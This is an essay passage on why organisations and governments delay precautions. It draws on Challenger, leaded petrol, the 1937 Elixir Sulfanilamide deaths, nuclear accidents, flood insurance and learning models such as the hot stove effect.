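Even an organisation that wants to learn may learn little from its own history. Levinthal and March (1993) argue in *The Myopia of Learning* that organisations tend to overlook the distant future, effects elsewhere in the system, and failures. Organisations learn by dividing a complicated problem among departments, each of which can try something and see a quick result. This usually improves performance, but it hides effects that cross departments or take years to appear.

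A local fix can also remove the pressure for a larger one. Levinthal and March give the example of customers adapting to a product's faults, which gives the manufacturer less reason to correct the faults. Something similar seems to have happened with the shuttle's seals. Each new leak-test pressure or calculation of the maximum erosion dealt with the latest surprise and made it easier to put off redesigning the joint.

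Competent organisations overlook failures partly because they have so few. As Levinthal and March put it, "Experience rarely generates a rare event." They expect people who work in nuclear safety to come to overestimate their ability to prevent a disaster. Organisations make this worse by promoting people whose projects went well, including those who were merely lucky.

Suppose 500 managers take a shortcut that causes a serious failure in 5 per cent of projects, while 500 careful managers have a failure rate of 1 per cent. After ten projects each, about 299 of the first group and 452 of the second will have had no failures. If the company promotes only managers with clean records, about 40 per cent of its senior managers will have taken the shortcut and never seen it cause a serious failure. They can honestly tell a worried engineer that in their experience it is safe. The share will be higher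 if the shortcut also saves money and the company rewards managers for that.

### What could these theories predict?

The Challenger and Titan investigators, like Turner and Vaughan, began with a disaster and worked backwards, so their accounts are subject to the hindsight and selective searching that affect any accident inquiry. The danger may not have stood out at the time. Michael Weeks, the NASA official who approved the 1983 waiver, told the Rogers Commission that people in the programme considered the booster probably "one of the least worrisome things" they had.

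Turner's theory is the hardest to test, because some information is scattered in every organisation. A fair test would compare organisations that had disasters with similar ones that did not, and the people counting misread signals would not know which were which. Vaughan's theory makes a more definite prediction. If deviance is becoming normal, we would expect the organisation to raise its limit of acceptable damage after each surprise to include what has just happened. Anyone can look for this in dated documents before an accident. In August 1985 an outsider could have seen that NASA had gone from expecting no O-ring erosion to accepting a calculated maximum, and had then kept flying after erosion on one ring exceeded it. The outsider could not have predicted from this whether or when a shuttle would be lost.

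The loss of the shuttle Columbia was something like a test of her theory. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because foam from the fuel tank had punched a hole in its wing during launch. The design rules did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but investigators found that foam had come loose on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and that NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The part was different from the one that failed on Challenger, and so were most of the managers, which counts against blaming Challenger only on the individuals involved. But Vaughan helped the Columbia investigators, so their findings were not an independent check on her theory. A second disaster also doesn't show how many organisations accept small departures from their standards and never have an accident.

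Levinthal and March's argument can be tested without an accident, by asking people how large they think a risk is. If it is right, the most confident people should be those whose careers have gone well and who are furthest from the damaged parts. Feynman found roughly this at NASA. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights.

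## Why do governments wait for a disaster?

A government can often make a company address a hazard, but the officials who would order this have their own reasons to delay. A minister may believe a warning and still expect that acting on it will win no votes, anger an industry, or mostly benefit people in another country.

### What American voters rewarded

The best-known evidence on whether voters reward precaution comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared how about 3,100 American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness there in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood control. The analysis accounted for lasting differences between counties and for the national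 mood in each election, so it measured whether a county's vote shifted when federal spending there changed.

When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending won no detectable votes, even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

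Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in damage. In their data, spending 1 per cent more on preparedness over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. The protection also helps in later cycles, but Healy and Malhotra assume that it wears out by 6 per cent a year and that future savings are worth 4 per cent less for each year of waiting. Together, these two assumptions divide the value of the protection by about 1.47 every four years. Adding up the savings from all future cycles gives 7.37 / 0.47, or between $15 and $16 per dollar.

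The arithmetic is right, but the result is much less precise than it looks. The 0.105 has a standard error of 0.042, so its 95 per cent range runs from about 0.02 to 0.19, which puts the return between roughly $3 and $27. The estimate counts damage to property and crops but leaves out lives saved, which makes it too low, and any money that states added to federal projects, which makes it too high. It is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar will achieve less if governments fund the most urgent projects first. Still, preventing even $3 of damage would be a good return on a dollar.

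### Did voters know?

Voters can only reward spending they have heard of. Federal preparedness spending, excluding grants to fire departments, never exceeded $1.59 per person in the three years before any of these elections. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters noticed larger projects more, but they had no data on news coverage. In an article for Good Authority early in the coronavirus pandemic, Malhotra acknowledged that he and Healy had no direct evidence of why voters behaved as they did.

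In their data, relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, and voters gave no credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so voters may prefer cheques to public works, whether before or after a flood.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. A second survey in 2023, when the pandemic was less on people's minds, gave similar results. Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending.

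People may overstate their prudence in surveys, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures for disaster prevention to voters at general elections. Nine of them (82 per cent) passed, compared with 75 per cent of such measures on all subjects. But if one more had failed, the pass rate for prevention would have been slightly below average. Some of the votes also followed a disaster, as when Californians approved money for levees after Hurricane Katrina.

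Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, found that the median respondent would give about 48 per cent of a disaster budget to preparedness. They stress that this is significantly below half, but it is about eight times the 6 per cent of the combined total that preparedness received in Healy and Malhotra's figures.

The election results and the surveys are compatible, because the surveys told people what a governor had spent, whereas most voters in real elections probably had no idea. There is therefore good evidence that voters do not reward preparedness in American presidential elections, but not that voters do not want preparedness. Politicians seem to confuse the two. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public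 cares more about help after disasters.

### Why sensible voters might punish prevention

Even voters who know about the spending and want protection may have a reason to vote against the politician who provides it. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters see how much an incumbent spends on prevention but not why. The politician may want to protect people or to steer money to friends, and the disaster that would show whether the money was well spent may not come for decades.

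A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this discourages prevention. Suppose one politician in five is self-serving. Honest incumbents propose a large prevention project only when it is worthwhile, which is in 20 per cent of terms. Self-serving ones propose it in 90 per cent of terms because their friends get the contracts. By Bayes' rule, an incumbent who proposes the project has a 53 per cent chance of being self-serving (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16)), and one who does not has a 3 per cent chance (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.64)). A new candidate has a 20 per cent chance, so voters do best to replace the incumbent who proposed the project and keep the one who did not.

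Politicians can anticipate voters' suspicion of big spenders. Honest incumbents who want to stay in office therefore drop good projects, and self-serving ones hold back to avoid looking self-serving. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters are certain they are getting too little prevention, but they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more. Even if voters promised to reward prevention, they would have a reason to break that promise on election day, because they would still be choosing between people and would be suspicious of the big spender.

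A laboratory experiment supports the part of this argument about suspicion. According to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, Talbot Andrews and her colleagues had students, in groups of five, pay real money to prevent simulated disasters. Only the leader of each group knew what prevention cost, and the leader could exaggerate it. When leaders could profit from exaggerating, the others trusted them less and contributed less. The study had only thirty students, however, and when Gilens and colleagues offered the risk of corruption as a reason to prefer relief, respondents rated it between fair and good, below several other reasons. The imaginary governors are also a weak test of the model, because respondents read that the money had gone to prevention and had little reason to question motives.

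Nicholas Short, one of the survey's authors, has told officials that they are wrong to fear voters, provided the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain it, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Those conditions would remove much of the suspicion that produces Gailmard and Patty's result.

Voters see even less in a related model from *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015). They observe neither a policymaker's ability nor actions, and judge only by outcomes. If a crisis is rare enough, an ambitious policymaker neglects to prepare for it and works on things that bring results in ordinary times. A crisis with a 1 per cent chance each year has about a 4 per cent chance of occurring in a four-year term, so in about 96 per cent of terms the policymaker suffers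 no consequences for the neglect.

This suggests that governments are likely to prepare more where disasters are common. Bussell (2025) makes roughly this argument in *Shocks and Politics*, drawing on thirteen countries in Africa and South Asia. People who have lived through one badly handled cyclone can judge whether the government does better in the next. Bussell argues that rulers prepare when many people have suffered before and the opposition is strong enough to use their anger. With most new technologies, voters have no comparable history of disasters to judge the government by.

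### A few who pay and many who benefit

Officials have to consider other groups besides voters, including the firms they regulate. Suppose a safety rule would cost three firms $30 million each and save 100 million people $2 each. The rule would save $200 million in total and cost $90 million. But each firm would gain by spending up to $30 million to defeat it, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save $2. The firms can also hire experts and know which officials to contact. The people who would benefit may not know they are at risk, and some may not have been born yet.

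*Austerity Reduces Public Health Investment* similarly argues that governments readily cut preventive health care when money is short because it is a "quiet" policy, without strong support from interest groups or the public.

### Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a small amount of tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, a form of uneven burning that wastes power. The company's researchers knew that ethanol also worked, but petrol needed far more of it. Anyone could make ethanol, while General Motors could patent the use of lead. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in February 1923 under the name "Ethyl", which did not mention lead.

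The first official warning came in October 1922, before the additive went on sale. William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, told his superiors that it was a "serious menace to public health" and predicted that lead dust would settle along busy streets. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, raised the matter with the manufacturers, Midgley replied that they had considered it seriously but had done no experiments. He thought the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, and a few weeks later he took time off to recover from lead poisoning.

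General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, and the bureau agreed to submit its papers to Ethyl for "comment, criticism, and approval" before publishing them.

In late October 1924 five men died at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, after tetraethyl lead had made them delirious. About 35 of the 49 men who worked with the substance there fell seriously ill. Workers also died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. Within days, the Bureau of Mines announced that its test animals had shown no harm from leaded exhaust.

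Severe harm came less than two years after the first sale. But the men who died had handled the concentrated additive, so their deaths provided little evidence of how small amounts in the air would affect everyone else. Manufacturers could make their plants safer without answering that question.

The Surgeon General held a one-day conference on 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales in the meantime. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the lead additive a "gift of God" that would make oil supplies last longer. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that nobody can control the air outdoors the way an employer can control the air in a factory.

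Robert Kehoe, a physician who worked for the manufacturers, promised that they would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that it endangered the public. Sales would therefore continue while somebody looked for proof. The engineers at Thiokol faced the same burden of proof on the night before Challenger's launch, when they had to prove that the seals would fail.

A committee of experts had about seven months to assess leaded petrol. It examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers in Ohio, and reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel. That was a fair reading of its findings, but the committee also warned that harm might appear after longer or wider use, and asked Congress to pay for further research. Congress did not fund it, and sales resumed. By 1936 about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

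For the next four decades, most of the research came from Kehoe's University of Cincinnati laboratory, which the lead, oil and car industries paid for. Kehoe found lead in people who had no contact with leaded petrol, and argued that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level. But his comparison groups had taken in lead from other sources, such as glazed pottery. In 1959, when Ethyl wanted to add more lead, the Public Health Service agreed but regretted that it had not done the research recommended in 1926.

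The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as was natural. Kehoe had called these levels normal because they were typical. Policy changed partly because of concern about lead in people and partly because car makers wanted to fit catalytic converters to meet new limits on other pollutants. Lead ruins the converters, so General Motors itself now needed unleaded petrol.

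In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol and began reducing the lead in the rest. Ethyl sued. In 1976 an appeals court ruled by five votes to four that the EPA could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm, which reversed Kehoe's rule. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Poorer countries took longer, partly because manufacturers kept selling the additive to them. In 2010 the chemical company Innospec pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia, who were helping to keep it on sale. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 99 years after Clark's warning.

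Historians often describe this as manufactured doubt, meaning that an industry makes evidence of harm look weaker or less settled than it is to delay regulation. The clearest example is the tobacco industry, where an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "Doubt is our product." The description fits leaded petrol less well. In 1925 nobody knew what low doses of lead did over a lifetime, and Henderson had no measurements to support his prediction. Kehoe may well have believed his own results. The manufacturers only had to pay for most of the research and insist that everyone wait for it, because the doubt already existed. The most avoidable mistake was probably the government's failure to fund its own studies in 1926.

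### Leaving the cost to others

Officials may also wait because someone else could act instead. For example, two states might share a river and both allow a chemical that pollutes it. Each ban costs the state that adopts it 6 in lost business and is worth 4 to each state. The first number in each cell of the table is State A's gain or loss.

| | State B bans | State B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **State A bans** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
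| **State A waits** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B bans the chemical, A gets 4 by waiting and 2 by banning it too. If B waits, A gets 0 by waiting and loses 2 by banning it. Each state does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait and get 0 when they could have had 2 each. Adding more states increases the waste but doesn't change the choice. With ten states on the river, one ban would cost 6 and be worth 40 in total, but the state that imposed it would still lose 2. Some models of a race to build AI have a similar structure.

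A national government could ban the chemical in both states, but its help can also make local governments less careful. Bussell notes the argument that local governments have less reason to prepare if they expect a higher authority to pay for relief. By Healy and Malhotra's figures, federal relief rose from 11 cents per dollar of damage in the 1988 election cycle to 59 cents in the 2004 cycle. If a town pays for its own levee and bears the damage that relief doesn't cover, a $10 million levee would have to prevent about $11 million of damage to be worthwhile for the town at the 1988 rate, and about $24 million at the 2004 rate.

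Both states in the table believe the warning and correctly work out what is best for them. The voters in Gailmard and Patty's model and firms that fight a costly rule also act rationally. Of the explanations considered here, only the claim that voters are short-sighted requires people to make a mistake, and voters' ignorance of the spending might explain the evidence for that claim just as well. *Learning about Voter Rationality* likewise shows that events outside politicians' control can change how people vote even if voters are rational.

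More convincing warnings would therefore not help the two states, but a binding agreement would. Facing the same choice every year could also help. If each state lifts its ban for good once the other does, a state that lifts its ban first gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Each state is then at least as well off keeping its ban, as long as the chance of the situation continuing for another year is at least one half. This works only if each state can see what the other is doing and the harm leaves both able to respond.

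Rivalry between countries does not explain well why they were slow to ban leaded petrol. Most of the lead settled near the roads where cars burned the petrol, so a country that banned it kept most of the benefit and had little reason to wait for its neighbours. Industry pressure and the demand for proof explain the delay better. Rivalry is a better explanation for the oil companies' behaviour, because a refiner that gave up lead alone would have had to sell petrol that knocked or cost more to make, while a rule for the whole industry put every refiner in the same position.

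## Does harm teach the right lesson?

The deaths at Bayway in 1924 gave manufacturers a reason to make their plants safer, but not to give up leaded petrol. So even when harm changes behaviour, as in the hot stove comparison, the change can be too narrow. It can also be too broad, or wear off before the danger returns.

### When a disaster changes policy

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon gave a still-standard account of why some problems lead to new laws and others do not. Officials notice problems, experts work on solutions, and political moods shift, mostly independently. Big changes become possible when, at the same time, people cannot deny the problem, a workable proposal already exists, and politicians want to act. Kingdon called this a policy window. It usually closes quickly, so somebody has to be ready to push a proposal through.

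A disaster can suddenly make a problem undeniable. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, calls these focusing events and compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals a possible greater harm, and affects a particular place or group. The public and officials also learn of it at about the same time, so an industry has little chance to prepare its own account. Asbestos disease meets almost none of these conditions, because the victims died years apart and often far from the factory.

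*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it. Their results varied a good deal. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over cleaning up spills. Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were hard to see and people were already divided over nuclear power.

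Even after harm draws attention to a risk, a government can adopt a policy and still fail to carry it out, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points out. Birkland has also cautioned against assuming that a disaster makes the real problem clear.

Kingdon's account is easier to apply after a law has passed than before, because a historian can then nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician. The account is more useful for asking what a particular disaster added to what was already there.

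### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 the main American drug law was more than thirty years old. It covered impure and mislabelled drugs, but a company could legally sell a deadly drug if the label was accurate and the drug met its stated strength.

In June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland had introduced a bill to replace the old law. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill, tells its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Makers of patent medicines fought it, publishers feared for their advertising income, and apple growers resented limits on insecticide residues. Federal law barred the FDA from lobbying Congress, so the agency assembled an exhibition of dangerous and useless products that the old law could not stop. A journalist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". By the autumn of 1937 the Senate had passed two versions of the bill, but it was stuck in the House.

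That June a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee had reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and very effective drug against streptococcal infections. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require such a test. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys, but apparently nobody at Massengill had looked for this warning.

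The first shipments went out in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard of deaths in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and three days later a New York doctor told the FDA. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search for the remaining bottles. One inspector found a bottle on a dead man's grave, where his family had left it with his spoons and dishes. Inspectors and their helpers recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) reports that the remaining six gallons or so killed 105 people, many of them children with sore throats.

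The FDA could seize the medicine only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

### What the deaths changed

Copeland's 1933 bill would have banned drugs that were dangerous when taken as directed. That would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the elixir, but only once it was on sale. Cavers thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even under the strictest of the earlier bills. The drafters had deliberately limited the FDA to looking for violations after they occurred, and he doubted that Congress would have accepted anything like a licensing system.

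After the deaths, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman introduced bills to control new drugs before sale, and Congress included a version in the final law. A company now had to send the government evidence that a new drug was safe, and could begin selling it after 60 days unless officials objected or needed more time. The deaths therefore won support for an existing proposal and also led Congress to add a safeguard that the proposal's drafters had not thought feasible.

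It is less certain that the deaths got the bill passed. FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* says that the public outcry pushed it through Congress. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call accounts like this the "tragedy narrative" of regulation. In it, a dramatic event shows the harm an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and politicians respond with rules. They note that scholars now routinely explain new regulation this way, and that the narrative competes with capture theory, in which industries shape regulation to suit themselves.

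The outcry is the weakest part of this narrative in 1938. According to Cavers, the bill never attracted widespread public attention. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once, in 1935, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Cavers also thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some new law would pass. He admitted to being biased. The deaths may well have horrified people who had not heard of the bill, but those people could hardly have pressed Congress to pass it.

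A small group of officials, legislators and women's organisations had been pressing for a stronger law for years, which fits Kingdon's account better. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, used the deaths to argue for it. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason Foundation's review of a later book by Carpenter, reports that he documents how FDA officials exploited opportunities to extend their influence. The deaths probably sped up the law, but mainly because these people were ready to use them.

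Campbell also listed drugs that had already killed or blinded people, including dinitrophenol, which was still doing so. Those deaths and injuries, spread over several years, had not been enough. The elixir killed its victims within about two months, and everyone could see that it was responsible.

### Poisons and useless cures

The new law dealt with poisonous drugs much better than with useless ones. Cavers gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold as a treatment for diabetes. The weed was harmless, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die, and the death would look like one from diabetes. Copeland's original bill would have put drug advertising under the FDA, but in March 1938, five months after the elixir deaths, Congress left it with the Federal Trade Commission, whose penalties Cavers considered too weak to deter anyone. The elixir case had not drawn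 attention to false advertising.

The next drug disaster had almost the opposite result. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of severe birth defects, mainly abroad. Ballentine credits the 1938 rule on new drugs with sparing the United States a similar disaster. Congress then passed a pending drug bill in 1962 that required companies to wait for FDA approval and to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe. *New Rules for New Drugs* objects that the response went far beyond the case that provoked it, since nobody had disputed that thalidomide worked.

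That description is fair, but the rule wasn't a mistake. Useless drugs like Banbar had been killing people for decades with little notice. Requiring proof that drugs work was a sensible response, even though the disaster that led Congress to act had nothing to do with useless drugs.

### Three reactors and two treaties

The three best-known nuclear accidents had very different effects on international law. Three Mile Island, in 1979, did not lead to a treaty. American regulators responded by tightening operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which companies inspect each other's plants. Other countries sent observers and revised their own procedures. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, began offering voluntary safety reviews.

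The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments agreed on two binding conventions through the IAEA, one on quickly notifying other countries of an accident and the other on helping in an emergency.

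The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. It led to a non-binding action plan.

One explanation is that a disaster leads quickly to a treaty only if five conditions hold. A trusted organisation must already exist, the cause must be clear, the harm must cross borders, governments' interests must roughly agree, and somebody must have a solution ready. Chernobyl met all five. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, whose staff could both analyse a reactor accident and draft a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government was becoming more open. The Three Mile Island accident released hardly any radiation, and it exposed failings that the United States could correct by itself.

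Fukushima is harder to explain this way. The IAEA still existed, and the source of the radiation was known. It probably mattered more that the treaties on notification and assistance were already in force, so the accident did not expose the same gap in international law.

The coronavirus pandemic gives the explanation some support. The World Health Organization already existed and the harm crossed every border, but governments disagreed about the origin of the virus and much else. Their pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate, and the United States stayed out. By contrast, an organisation and substitute chemicals were already available for the 1987 ozone treaty. Still, a list of five conditions is easy to fit to a handful of cases, because when no treaty follows a disaster, at least one condition will usually turn out to have been missing.

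The conventions adopted after Chernobyl addressed the Soviet failure to warn neighbouring countries, but they did not require anyone to build or run reactors more safely. For that, the industry drew on its response to Three Mile Island, an accident seven years earlier that had led to no treaty. Nuclear operators founded a world association with inspections modelled on those of the American institute set up after that accident.

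### How long does a flood change behaviour?

A law stays in force after people have forgotten why it was passed, so precautions that individuals must renew every year are a better test of how long a lesson lasts.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied American flood insurance, which homeowners buy separately from ordinary home insurance. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it because of a flood, so a change in how many people buy insurance after a flood should mostly reflect a change in how likely they think another one is. Gallagher compared communities before and after large regional floods between 1990 and 2007, controlling for lasting differences between communities and for each state's circumstances in each year.

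In the year of a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8 per cent. It peaked the following year at 9 per cent above its level before the flood, so a town that had 100 policies would have had about 109. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Most people without insurance did not buy it even after a flood.

The same rise and decline occurred when a community flooded again. It was also about the same size after costly floods as after less costly ones, so people do not seem to have been learning how much damage a flood does.

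The jump is surprising because most communities already had decades of flood records and detailed public maps. Suppose a town has flooded in five of the last fifty years, including one of the last ten. The table compares two residents' estimates of the chance of a flood next year, one based on the whole record and the other on only the last ten years.

| | Whole record | Last ten years only |
| --- | --- | --- |
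| Before the new flood | 10% | 10% |
| Just after it, if the earlier flood still counts | 12% | 20% |
| After ten more dry years | 10% | 0% |

A resident who judges flood risk from recent memory has much more reason to buy insurance after a flood and then drop it than one who uses fifty years of records. Gallagher found that buyers' behaviour fitted short memory better. In a later summary, Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods with a cluster of cancer cases that all occurred within three years, and suggests that people find it harder to use information from long ago.

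But the people who experienced the flood may not have forgotten it. Some of them moved away, and newcomers may judge the risk only from the years since they arrived. Insurance did fall back faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with more people moving in showed no significantly different pattern. Gallagher could not see who dropped each policy, so the data do not show how much of the decline came from forgetting and how much from people moving. The same question arises in any organisation that replaces its staff. A reminder would help people who forgot, but newcomers would need to be told about the flood.

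People also responded to floods in other communities. In communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one, purchases rose about a third as much as in flooded communities, and the effect lasted six years. In the computer game about villages, by contrast, hardly anyone moved because of disasters elsewhere. The rise in purchases was as large when the dry and flooded communities had quite different flood histories as when their histories were similar, so the news seems to have reminded viewers of floods in general more than it informed them about their own risk.

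Dropping flood insurance is sometimes reasonable. Gallagher reports that most owners paid 30 to 40 per cent more than the damage the government expected, because premiums also covered the programme's running costs. The case for buying is much stronger in the riskiest areas. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* found that premiums there covered only about two-thirds of owners' own costs, yet fewer than 60 per cent of owners bought a policy. Gallagher suggests contracts that last several years or renew automatically, so that owners who buy soon after a flood would stay insured as their memory of it fades.

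### The hot stove effect

The flood insurance example shows people returning to old habits too soon, but people can also avoid something for too long. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after this remark and showed that it can come from the ordinary habit of repeating what has worked, without any special fear of risk.

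Suppose a risky option pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, which makes it worth +1 on average. A safe option always pays 0. A learner who does not know the odds follows these steps:

1. Try the risky option.
2. Work out the average of everything it has paid so far.
3. If the average is 0 or more, go back to step 1.
4. If the average is below 0, take the safe option from then on.

Half of all learners lose on the first try. Their average is then −1, so they never try again. They permanently believe that the option is bad, because only another try could correct them. The other half start with +3 and continue.

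A few learners who win on the first try also quit later, after a run of losses. Let q be the chance that a learner's running total ever falls below zero. Half of learners fall below zero on the first try. The other half have 3 points and must drop four points to fall below zero. The chance of ever dropping one point is q, so the chance of dropping four is q⁴. This gives q = ½ + ½q⁴, or q ≈ 0.54. About 54 per cent of learners therefore end up avoiding an option that is good on average, and the other 46 per cent gradually learn its true value.

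If the risky option pays +1 or −3 instead, it is bad on average. Half of the learners again start with a win and overestimate it, but they keep trying it, and all of them eventually see enough losses to stop. Underestimates persist because learners who think an option is worse than it is avoid it, and so never see the results that would correct them.

Learners could reduce the error by trying the option several times before judging it, but if the option is the bad one, they risk more harm with each try.

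| Tries before deciding | Chance of rejecting the good option | Average loss if the option is the bad one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 2 |
| 4 | 6% | 4 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 20 |

Denrell and March argue more generally that slower learning or less reliable memory makes people more willing to take risks and try new things, but also more likely to persist with something bad. Forgetting therefore harms the homeowner who drops insurance, but it may help someone who was put off by bad luck on a first try.

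More intelligence does not remove the problem. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) explains that even a rational algorithm can have this bias, since testing an option that looks bad may not be worthwhile. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias remains even if learners choose the option less often rather than giving it up. It also shows that most learners who follow Bayes' rule will underestimate an option.

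The effect depends on learners seeing only the results of their own choices. An uninsured homeowner still finds out whether the river floods. A country that gives up a technology can watch others use it, so societies should be less prone to this error.

### Did Americans learn too much from Three Mile Island?

People who think harm can make us too cautious often point to American nuclear power. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, yet companies cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and regulators approved no new commercial ones until 2012. Coal plants generated much of the electricity those reactors would have produced, and air pollution from coal kills people every year without a single event that draws public attention.

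The accident may deserve less of the blame. American companies were already cancelling reactors before 1979, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The safety rules that followed the accident raised costs further, but they also made reactors safer. The political division that Birkland describes also existed before the accident. Showing that the accident caused too much caution would require estimating how many reactors companies would have built without it, and how much coal those reactors would have replaced.

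Americans also didn't behave quite like the learner who quits after one loss. They kept running most of their reactors and could watch other countries build more, so they continued to get evidence about ordinary reactors. The hot stove effect fits new designs better. Nobody can collect a safety record for a reactor that hasn't been built, and if fear of the old reactors kept a safer design off the market, no accident would have revealed the mistake.

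## When is it reasonable to wait for more evidence?

Every precaution has drawbacks, including giving up a technology. When nobody builds reactors, for example, coal plants run in their place and pollute. Some warnings are also false. An official who does not act on a warning may therefore have made a sound decision, even if the predicted harm then occurs.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

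Suppose someone warns a government of a danger. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss a precaution would prevent, and C the cost of the precaution. On average the precaution prevents a loss of p × L × s, so it is worth taking if this exceeds C, which means p must be greater than C / (L × s).

If the precaution costs 1 and would prevent half of a loss of 100, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 per cent. The table shows the average result for a government that acts on a hundred separate warnings of this kind.

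| Probability that each harm occurs | Cost of all the precautions | Loss prevented | Precautions that look needless afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 2% | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 5% | 100 | 250 | 95 |
| 20% | 100 | 1,000 | 80 |

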